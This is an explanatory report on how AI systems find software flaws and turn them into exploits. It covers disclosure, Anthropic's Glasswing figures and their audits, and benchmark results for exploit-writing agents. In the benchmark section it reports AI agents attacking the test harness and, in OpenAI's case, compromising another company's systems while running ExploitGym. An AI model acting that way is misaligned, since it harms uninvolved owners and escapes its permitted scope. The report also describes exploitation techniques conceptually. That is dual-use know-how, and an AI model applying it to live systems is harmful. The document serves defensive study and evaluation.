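# From AI-found software flaws to working cyberattacks: exploitation, disclosure, evaluation and limits on action

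## What separates knowing of a software flaw from being able to attack with it?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that could let someone break its security rules, for instance by running their own code on someone else's computer or reading private files. Security researchers have looked for such flaws for decades, partly by reading source code and partly by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. AI systems built on large language models now look for them too. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, uses Claude to search widely used open-source software for flaws, and notes that maintainers of such software face a rising volume of security reports.

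Several stages separate a report of a flaw from an attack, and each requires something that the earlier work did not provide.

| Stage | What it newly requires | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate finding | Some knowledge of the code, or an unexplained crash | Source code or a test machine |
| Confirmed vulnerability | Evidence that the flaw is real and breaks a security rule | Source code or a test machine |
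| Trigger | An input that makes the flaw show itself | A test machine |
| Exploit | Control over the running program and a way past its mitigations | A test machine |
| Attack path | A reachable target, a configuration in which the exploit works, and any further access | Documents and, often, the target itself |
| Operation with an effect | A decision to act | The target itself |

One invented example illustrates all of them. A free library opens pictures in a common format, and thousands of programs use it instead of writing their own code. Every file in the format starts with a width and a height. The library multiplies the two, reserves that much memory and copies the pixels in. For a few extremely large sizes, the product is too big for the space the program has for it, so it wraps round to a small number, as an odometer rolls over to zero. The library then reserves too little memory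 for the picture, and the excess data overwrites whatever the program has stored in the adjacent memory.

### Candidates, vulnerabilities and the CVE list

Suppose an AI system reads the library's source code and flags the multiplication. This is a candidate finding, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. It may well be wrong, because another part of the library might reject absurd sizes before the multiplication happens. Anthropic counts "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced as a candidate, before any triage. Outside security firms then review findings, and the share they confirm as real includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. In its update of 2 November 2026, Anthropic lowered its count of findings reported to maintainers because many had turned out to be duplicates of its own other findings.

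Confirming the flaw requires knowing enough of the surrounding code to show that a picture from outside can reach the faulty lines and harm security. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed flaws, sets the usual standard in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour without a security impact should not count. A library that only garbles an absurdly large picture has an ordinary bug, but it has a vulnerability if the picture lets any stranger knock a photo server offline. Under these rules, the example contains one vulnerability, because the buffer overflow (the surplus pixels) happens only as a result of the integer overflow (the number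 that wraps round).

Each vulnerability in the catalogue has an identifier, the CVE ID, and a record that describes it. Authorised organisations, many of them suppliers of the affected products, assign the identifiers. A CVE ID simply lets a supplier, a hospital and a security firm know that they are all talking about the same flaw. The assigning organisation must often rely on experience and judgement to decide whether a vulnerability exists at all. A CVE ID is therefore good evidence that competent people accept the flaw as real, but weak evidence that an attacker could do much with it.

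### Why a crash is not yet control

A trigger is an input that makes the flaw show itself, often as a crash, without giving an attacker control. In the example, it is a picture file with an implausible width and height. Triggers do not always come after confirmation. A fuzzer produces the crash first, and people then have to explain it. Someone reading source code may be confident of a flaw but have no input that sets it off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on 898 real vulnerabilities, includes some flaws that people found by means such as code audits. Those entries came without triggers, so the researchers had Claude write them and then checked each one by hand.

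The crash usually happens because the surplus pixels have overwritten something the program needs or run past the memory the operating system gave it, so the system shuts the program down. A phone user can reopen the app, and although the interruption may matter more on a server, the sender of the picture gains nothing else from it. Some crashes in testing are even further from an attack because the tester's own checks cause them. Fuzzing projects often build programs with these checks, called sanitizers, which stop the program at the first memory error. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild such programs without sanitizers because nobody could have exploited them otherwise.

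The same flaw could do more harm, because the memory next to the small area might hold an address that the program uses to decide which instructions to run next. If the picture's bytes overwrite that address, an attacker who chose those bytes has some influence over what the program does. An exploit is a working method that uses such influence to gain something forbidden. Wang and colleagues write that exploitation turns a vulnerability, "which is not yet an attack", into a concrete security impact. An attacker tends to get there step by step, from misplacing a few bytes to reading or writing memory at will, and then to running code. This requires a different kind of knowledge from the earlier stages, because an exploit depends on how the program arranges its memory while it runs, and not only on what the programmer wrote in the source code.

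Modern systems also have mitigations, defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Address randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places each time a program starts, so the attacker does not know which address to write. A stack canary is a secret value stored near an important address, which the program checks to detect overwriting. A sandbox limits what a program can access, even after an attacker controls it. Someone attacking through the picture library might therefore need a second flaw to learn where things are in memory and a third to escape the sandbox. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says that each of its published reports typically reveals one part of such a chain, and that an attacker must do substantial further research to complete the chain and make it reliable.

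An entire attack may depend on a step that has no CVE ID, because under the CVE Program's rules, the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect mitigation should not ordinarily count as a vulnerability in its own right.

Some vulnerabilities cannot give any attacker control. The excess data may always hit a protected region first, or the attacker may be unable to choose the bytes that matter. A working exploit shows that a flaw is dangerous under the conditions of the trial, but it is hard to prove that a flaw cannot be exploited, because a more skilful attacker might succeed where others failed. Wang and colleagues concede that some failures in their test may come from flaws that no one could exploit to run code, and they do not have a known working exploit for every task to check against.

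### The same flaw on different machines

Suppose someone has a reliable exploit for the picture library. It works against a particular version of a program with particular settings, but many machines contain the library in a different program, version or configuration.

A photo-sharing site uses the flawed library to make a thumbnail of every picture a stranger uploads, so anyone with an internet connection can send it the malicious file. A hospital archive uses the same library on an internal network and opens only images from the hospital's own scanners, so an attacker would first have to get inside that network or tamper with a scanner. An accounting program includes the library because another component needed it years ago, but never opens pictures. A fourth machine accepts pictures from outside, but its maker switched off support for the malicious file's format. A list of computers that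 contain the library would show all four, but only the photo site is open to a direct attack from the internet.

An attack path is the sequence of steps by which an attacker reaches a goal on a particular real system. It depends on reachability (whether the attacker's input can get to the flawed code), configuration, and access (the accounts, permissions or network position that later steps need). Even at the photo site, the exploit may give control only of the small process that makes thumbnails, while the customers' private albums sit on another server. The exploit may also need to be adapted for each target. Wang and colleagues observe that a change of version or settings can alter the behaviour of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, so much that an exploit needs tailoring to each build.

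American government policy has moved towards this view of risk. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to rank their security updates by risk. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says agencies must ask whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers have already used, whether an adversary can automate every step of the exploitation, and whether success would give partial or total control. Exposure depends on the machine, so studying the picture library's code would not reveal it. Agencies previously had to go by standard severity scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that they no longer have to, because a severity label alone is not enough to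 decide what to fix first.

### Known exploitation, zero-days and the patch gap

Once a path exists, the last stage is deciding to use it. Someone sends the picture to the photo site for a purpose, and the albums leak or the site goes down. This stage may need no new technical discovery. CISA tries to track it in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* distinguishes "exploitable" flaws from "exploited" ones. "Exploitable" describes how easily an attacker could use a flaw, while "exploited" means there is reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if it has been exploited, has a CVE ID and has a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot,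 a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning machines for the flaw, researching an exploit and publishing a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how exploitation would work, do not count. A catalogue entry therefore shows that someone tried to use the flaw in a real attack, but not that the attack caused harm. A flaw missing from the catalogue may still have been exploited, since some attacks go unnoticed. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, agreed in 2024, requires suppliers to report "actively exploited vulnerabilities", a similar notion that *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares with the American one.

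Timing matters as much as evidence. The picture library's flaw is a zero-day while no fix exists. Once the flaw is public or the maintainers have fixed it, it becomes an n-day for as long as many machines still run the old version. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is released and when users install it. This gap can be long for a library, because every program that carries its own copy must be updated separately.

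Finders commonly practise coordinated disclosure to keep attackers from learning of a flaw too early. They report it privately to those who can fix it and publish the details after an agreed or fixed time. During this embargo, everyone who has been told keeps the flaw secret. The secrecy is weakened by rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw independently. Google Project Zero says this happens often enough to shape its policy. The fix can also reveal the flaw. Attackers compare the old code with the new and quickly work out what was wrong, even where the supplier has withheld the details, so Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw. In the example, the new check on width and height would lead attackers to the old multiplication. CISA warned in its June 2026 notice that AI may further shorten the time defenders have between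 a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw.

### What defenders do with exploits

Responsible researchers also build exploits, rather than stopping at an input that triggers the flaw, because exploits help defenders as well as attackers. The maintainers of the picture library may have a hundred crash reports waiting, and they can use an exploit for one of them to decide which to fix first. Wang and colleagues list three defensive uses: judging how severe a flaw is, deciding the order of patches, and checking that mitigations hold. According to CISA, researchers and suppliers regularly exchange proofs of concept so that suppliers can develop a fix. Maintainers can also run the exploit against the new version to check the fix. This check matters because, as Google Project Zero recalls, a first patch has on several occasions been incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

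CISA acknowledges that a public proof of concept can make attacks more likely. Google Project Zero publishes them anyway, arguing that almost none is ready for use in an attack, and that anyone able to do the remaining work could usually have found another way in. This argument is good as long as the remaining work is difficult. Project Zero first published it in 2019 and last updated the page in July 2025, and an AI system that could easily turn a partial exploit into a complete one would weaken it. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern, that capable attackers could finish exploits that AI agents had left incomplete. Defenders could still benefit from publication in that case, but they would have to patch faster.

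### Where analysis ends and action begins

Cyber-actuation here means an AI system acting on computers in real use. It covers probing, exploiting or changing live systems, as opposed to only analysing software. The term has no settled use, but similar terms appear in other work. OpenC2, a command language for cyber defence from the standards body OASIS, defines an actuator as the device or application that executes a command. The language assumes that someone has already decided to act, that the act is warranted, and that sender and recipient are authorised. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), a NATO design for a defensive software agent, puts both the choice of action and the actuators that carry it out inside the agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses "laboratory actuation" for AI systems that can operate laboratory equipment.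 In all three, the word refers to putting a decision into effect, and cyber-actuation keeps that sense. It includes defensive work, such as an agent installing the picture library's fix on a running hospital server.

Every stage up to and including the exploit can remain analysis, because a researcher can do all of it on machines that serve no other purpose. The line between analysis and action falls within the attack path stage. A defender who works out from documents and network plans which servers accept pictures from strangers is doing analysis. Sending a server traffic to see how it responds is action, even if the traffic does no harm and the owner never notices. This line falls earlier than the one CISA draws for its catalogue, where scanning does not count. CISA wants to know which flaws attackers use, while cyber-actuation concerns whether an AI system has touched a computer that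 somebody relies on. Probing a live server is still action when a hired tester does it legitimately, within the authorised scope (the systems and actions that the owner has permitted).

Testing an exploit on a copy of the target is a borderline case between analysis and attack. It belongs with analysis because a successful exploit, although it runs forbidden code, runs it on a machine set up for testing. Wang and colleagues gave their agents targets in isolated software containers and virtual machines, which the agents could reset to a clean state after a failed attempt. A cyber range provides a whole simulated network for the same purpose.

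That holds only while the copy is isolated from live networks. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025), which describes an AI agent built to devise new attacks on critical systems, requires the agent to stay in a simulation that verifiably has no possible connection to live networks. If a connection exists, the same agent running the same exploit may be doing analysis at one moment and attacking somebody's server the next, and nobody can tell from the test plan alone which it will be.

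## How well do AI systems find real flaws?

AI systems find many real flaws, including some that years of automated testing had missed. They also raise false alarms, and the largest public record of their findings, from Anthropic, consists mostly of candidate flaws that no outside reviewer has checked.

### How an agent searches

A fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them further, without needing to know what the program is for. An AI agent, by contrast, starts by reading the program. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe a workflow they used on operating systems, device drivers, firmware and web applications. The agent first surveys the software to learn where outside data enters and which components handle it. It then picks the components and kinds of flaw that look most promising, and forms hypotheses about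 what might be wrong. It tests each hypothesis, usually on a local copy, and discards or revises the ones that fail. People or other agents rank the remaining findings, which then go to whoever can fix them.

In the picture library, an agent might flag the multiplication as a possible flaw, create a picture file with an extreme size and run the library on it. If another part of the library rejects the file, the agent drops the possible flaw or gathers more evidence.

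Reading code exposes flaws that fuzzing rarely reaches. Bajaj and colleagues' agent found a faulty check in the core of Apple's operating systems. According to the programmer's comment, the code was supposed to reuse a memory area if it was large enough, but it reused the area when it was not. The flaw shipped in September 2023 and lasted until March 2026. Anyone who read those lines closely could have spotted it, but a fuzzer would have had to vary several sizes together to trigger it. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) describes a similar case in CGIF, a library for GIF images. According to Anthropic, tests that ran every line and branch of CGIF could still have missed the flaw, because it appears only after a particular sequence of operations.

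Fuzzers also rely on flaws causing a visible failure, usually a crash. A website that fails to check whether a user may see a record does not crash, but an agent can work out what the rule should have been and test whether the site enforces it.

AI agents and fuzzers work well together. Bajaj and colleagues found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel with AI-assisted methods, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE IDs so far. One bug had gone undetected through four years of continuous fuzzing because it occurs only when two distant parts of the code run at almost the same moment. A fuzzer that looks for new code to reach gets no signal that it is close to triggering such a bug. The agent identified the two parts as related and directed the fuzzer towards them.

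Automated searching for flaws predates these models. In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a contest for programs that find and patch flaws without human help. According to Bajaj and colleagues, its later AI Cyber Challenge added language models, and by the final in August 2025 the competing systems had found 18 zero-days in open-source software in real use. Google had announced in late 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. The main changes since then are the scale and Bajaj and colleagues' use of commercially available general-purpose models to get their results.

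### Why a plausible finding can be wrong

Unlike a crash reported by a fuzzer, an agent's hypothesis may describe something that cannot happen. In Bajaj and colleagues' work on Windows drivers, most of the agents' hypotheses were false. Source code for these drivers is seldom available, so the agents had to read code that a tool had reconstructed from the compiled program. They made fewer mistakes when the tool recovered more of the original structure, and they often overlooked a safety check in a neighbouring function. The team therefore used symbolic execution, which calculates whether any input could cause the suspected error, to discard impossible cases before a person saw them.

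Testing on a real device can settle questions that reading the code leaves open. One agent reported that a device's firmware used blank encryption keys for its Bluetooth connection. It asked the researchers to buy equipment for recording Bluetooth traffic, and the recordings showed that the device never activated the code with the blank keys. The agent then withdrew its claim.

A reported flaw can be a false positive even when its proof of concept works. Across about 25 web applications, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept that they had already run against a local copy. Bajaj and colleagues had other agents narrow the list to flaws that a remote attacker could control, which halved it. They then checked the rest by hand and still found many false positives, though they give no rate. Some of the attacks worked only under test conditions. Others depended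 on a misunderstanding of who was allowed to see what. For example, an agent reported that one user could read another's data when both had a right to it. A test can show that such access is possible, but whether it breaks a security rule depends on what the software's owners intended.

In October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel that produced 2,300 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them (74%), according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Those 1,700 are bugs that OpenAI's own system could trigger. Fixes by the software's owner are stronger evidence that flaws are real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing an Anthropic model.

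### Anthropic's findings as a funnel

Anthropic at first withheld the model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, gives selected companies and open-source developers access to it so that they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic publishes the results of its own open-source searches on a dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only this open-source part. The dashboard does not include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

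The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November gives these totals, here with the share that each represents:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
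| Known to be patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

The reports and the confirmed findings overlap only partly. Of the reports, 1,862 had passed through an outside firm. The other 3,225 went straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for all findings, and Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. Most confirmed findings have not led to a report. Some are duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

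The 94.2% rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity. In May, Claude had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates, or 27%, as critical or high. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, out of about 1,900 findings reviewed in total, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Roughly nine in ten reviews therefore went to the 27% of candidates that looked most serious. Findings that look minor may more often turn out to be harmless bugs, although the rate could also rise as models improve.

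The firms reproduce each issue they confirm, but their total still includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, such as those in code that is hardly ever reachable. Anthropic counts both because it learns the maintainers' view only after reporting, and it acknowledges that the firms sometimes make mistakes. A confirmed flaw may also be less serious than Claude rated it. Of the 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical by May, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

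Maintainers' verdicts vary widely between projects. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The encryption library wolfSSL received 74 reports and found only two false, according to the Russian-language *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). The results were much worse for curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainers had assessed 34 of 45 reports by early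 November and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

Flaws are unusually hard to find in curl. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, quotes the report from Mythos's first scan, in May, which described curl as "one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases in existence". The scan produced five findings: one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three that were false. The same tool will produce a higher proportion of bad reports on a project with fewer easy flaws left, so no single accuracy figure can describe it for every project.

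Patches are stronger evidence than confirmations, and Anthropic calls them the more reliable measure, but they come later. The 12% covers reports of very different ages, some only days old on 2 November. In May the figure was 6%, or 97 patches for 1,596 reports, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) recorded. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure at the time. Most reports were still within the 90 days that it allows before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for the fixes itself and probably misses some. Many maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle.

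### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

In June, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and he was particularly puzzled that almost nothing had been patched.

Anthropic's main answer to such doubts is a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of a finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic did not change the details after posting the hash, but not that the finding was correct.

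Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, has audited the ledger repeatedly. His June criticisms appear in Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and he added more in September, in Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November version answers some of them:

| Garrity's criticism | Position on 2 November 2026 |
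|---|---|
| The ledger omits CVE-2026-4747, a flaw Anthropic had publicised, and the CVE ID of a flaw in the publishing software Ghost (June) | Answered: Anthropic now lists both |
| The ledger has 202 fixes and the dashboard 421 (September) | Open: 217 against 629 |
| Severity ratings come without the CVSS inputs, the standard factors behind a severity score (June) | Open: the inputs are still missing |
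| Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, and maintainers 51.3% (September) | Partly answered: Anthropic compares Claude with the outside firms, not with maintainers |
| Withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumber fixes (September) | Explained, but the imbalance has grown |

Claude's severity rating matched the firms' in 88.0% of 1,868 cases, though the comparison covers only findings that went into the ledger. Agreement was lower on the findings Claude rated critical, with the firms agreeing on 170 of 302. Anthropic says Claude's ratings sometimes differ from maintainers' because many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see.

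In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the November ledger, and asks how these fit with a true positive rate of 94.2%. The figures can be consistent. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the flaw may still be real. An entry can count as withdrawn merely because an edit changed its hash. The ledger also contains findings that no firm reviewed, which the 94.2% rate does not cover. However, if more than a fifth of ledger entries repeat others, the headline total of 37,966 candidates probably represents considerably fewer separate flaws.

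VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which it describes as "reported", but maintainers have never received most of those findings and so could not have fixed them. KIberblick, which compared the audit with Anthropic's own figures, likewise concluded that part of the criticism is correct and part rests on a misreading. VulnCheck's claim of only 15 new fixes since September matches the ledger, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over about the same period. The ledger does not show a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic does not explain the difference between the two totals, so outsiders cannot match about 400 of the claimed fixes to ledger entries.

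Garrity also complained in June that ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day limit and still unpublished. Anthropic has since acknowledged overdue cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on the serious ones before publishing them. Garrity observed that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws when Anthropic reported them, presumably because they or someone else had found them first.

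### Checking and repair as the bottleneck

Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step" on its dashboard, and in October it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its totals support this. Between 22 May and 2 November, reviewed findings more than tripled, from 1,900 to 6,376. In that time Claude added almost 15,000 candidates, more than three for every review, and the unreviewed pool grew from about 21,000 to 31,590. At that pace, the firms would need about three years to review the pool even if Claude found nothing more. Duplicates and findings that go directly to maintainers would shorten that time.

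OSS Scanner avoids the delay from Anthropic's own checking by leaving that work to maintainers. Anthropic says it is meant for teams with time to handle more findings. Teams can pause the reports, and unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline, but someone still has to read them. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Its November count of direct reports was 3,225 after it removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, which suggests that some maintainers spent time on the same bug more than once.

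AI reports of software flaws have improved, but their volume is still a problem. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but told Help Net Security that Anthropic's were as good as people's, and sometimes better. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes a similar change at curl, where worthless "AI slop" gave way to "high quality chaos" in about March 2026. Good reports take maintainers more work than worthless ones, because they require a fix, tests and a new release as well as a review.

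Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. A serious bug found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Companies using Claude to repair their own code move faster, and patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Anthropic's commercial scanning service. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. If that is right, AI-written patches will help only as far as maintainers have time to check and release them.

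## How often can AI turn a known flaw into a working exploit?

AI agents usually fail to build a working exploit even when given a confirmed flaw and an input that triggers it, although the newest models fail less often. In ExploitGym, a test Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, the best agent exploited 17.5% of 898 known flaws within two hours with the usual mitigations off. With them on, the figure falls to about 5%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, OpenAI reports 42.4% on the same test.

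### The 87% claim of 2024

An earlier paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited a much higher share of n-days, 87% of the set tested, while nine other models exploited none.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in the set at least once in five tries. A single try worked 40% of the time. The agent had the CVE description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one of the 15, though it correctly identified five. It could also search the web, so it may not have worked out every attack by itself. The paper's abstract mentions the descriptions but not the five tries.

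Most of the flaws were in websites, and the others were in container software and a Python package. An attacker may be able to exploit a badly written website by typing the right text into a form, without controlling any memory. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploiting a web flaw as "essentially a single-step outcome". The study of these flaws was early evidence that a simple agent of 91 lines of code could carry out an attack from a public description of the flaw. It provides little evidence about attacks on browsers or operating systems.

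Today's models also do well on other software that can be exploited without controlling memory, such as smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulations of 12 smart contract exploits reported after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview had to find each flaw as well as exploit it, and it succeeded on all 12 within eight tries each.

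### ExploitGym's results

ExploitGym covers harder targets. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description and a trigger, but not the fix. It must make the target run code with privileges the agent should not have.

To prove this, the agent has to fetch a secret value that it cannot read by any legitimate means. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the flaw in question or some other one. Each agent had one attempt per flaw. The four models with the most successes did as follows, with the mitigations off except in the last column:

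| Model | All flaws (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Successes repeated with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |

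Three other models exploited 12 flaws or fewer. The top three models succeeded about equally often on V8 and on ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues call V8 substantially harder. The kernel was harder for every model in the table. All running programs share the kernel's memory, so an attacker can hardly predict its layout, and many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker does not fully control.

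One of GPT-5.4's successes shows that writing an exploit can take much more than triggering the flaw. The trigger crashed only a debugging version of V8, and in the release version it caused a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out why the error occurred, found a different input that made the release version read memory it should not, and built on that until it could run its own code. The exploit failed when V8's mitigations were turned back on.

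Agents often got the secret by exploiting a different flaw. If every route counts, Mythos Preview captured it on 226 tasks (25.2%) and GPT-5.5 on 210 (23.4%), which nearly closes the gap between the two models. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the original flaw was hopeless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases because they want to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, but the owner of a vulnerable program would care more about the higher figures.

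Standard mitigations, such as address randomisation and the sandbox around V8's memory, stopped most of the exploits, but the strongest models could still get past some of them. Wang and colleagues turned these mitigations on and reran each agent on the tasks it had already solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks (5.0% of all 898), and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 (2.3%). These percentages may be slightly low because the agents did not retry the tasks they had failed. Mythos Preview's success rate was highest on V8, where it succeeded again on 17 of 38 tasks, compared with 25 of 107 for ordinary programs.

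### Working from a compiled fix

ExploitGym's agents start with the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, but attackers often have neither. Many fixes reach users as compiled updates, so attackers have to compare the old and new versions without the source code.

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agent received compiled versions of the program from before and after the fix, without the names and comments that make source code readable. The researchers scored recovery of the flaw and exploitation separately. To show that it had recovered the flaw, the agent had to produce a trigger that caused the expected failure in the old version but not in the fixed one. To show exploitation, it had to read a secret from a server running the old version.

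The researchers checked by hand how each agent obtained the secret, because an agent with hacking skills may attack the test itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this also happened outside the laboratory, when OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while running ExploitGym.

| Agent | Recovered the flaw | Exploited the program | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
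| Codex with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 88% | 20% | $28.11 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 85% | 6% | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 64% | 0% | $38.34 |

Codex turned at most 23% of the flaws it recovered into exploits (20 of 88). The true rate could be lower, because an exploit counted even if it used a different flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues read the records of all 26 successful attempts, 20 by Codex and six by Claude. In 17, the changes in the fixed version pointed to the flaw that the agent exploited. In seven, the agent learned something from the fix, but the record does not show that the fix revealed the flaw it exploited. In four of those seven, Codex judged the repaired flaw too weak and looked for a better one. The remaining two records show no clear link to the fix.

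Codex also attempted 20 tasks both with and without the fixed version. With it, Codex recovered 18 flaws instead of 11 and exploited five programs instead of two. The difference of three exploits could be luck, because results vary considerably between runs. When Codex attempted 20 tasks three times each, it exploited 11.7% of them in an average run but 25% at least once. The larger rise in recovered flaws and the 17 records in which the fix led to the exploited flaw both suggest that having the fixed version helps.

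A written description of the flaw added little once the agent had the fixed version of the software. On 50 tasks, Codex exploited the flaw in 24% without descriptions and 20% with them. In 2024, GPT-4 had depended almost entirely on descriptions, but it had no fixed version to compare with the flawed one.

Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, this time with standard hardening, including stack canaries and address randomisation. Codex recovered 15 of the flaws and exploited two. Hardening probably explains much of the drop, though the researchers say that chance and trouble delivering the exploits to the test server also contributed.

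### What separates a trigger from an exploit

As the picture library example showed, an attacker needs several more steps to turn a trigger into an exploit. Agents can get stuck at any of them, and a pass-or-fail test does not show where.

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to find out. They divided exploitation into 16 steps and wrote automatic checks for each, with no AI judge. The test uses 41 V8 flaws reported since 2024, with V8's normal mitigations on. Agents see the source code of the fix and have 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each point in at least one of three runs:

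| Point reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
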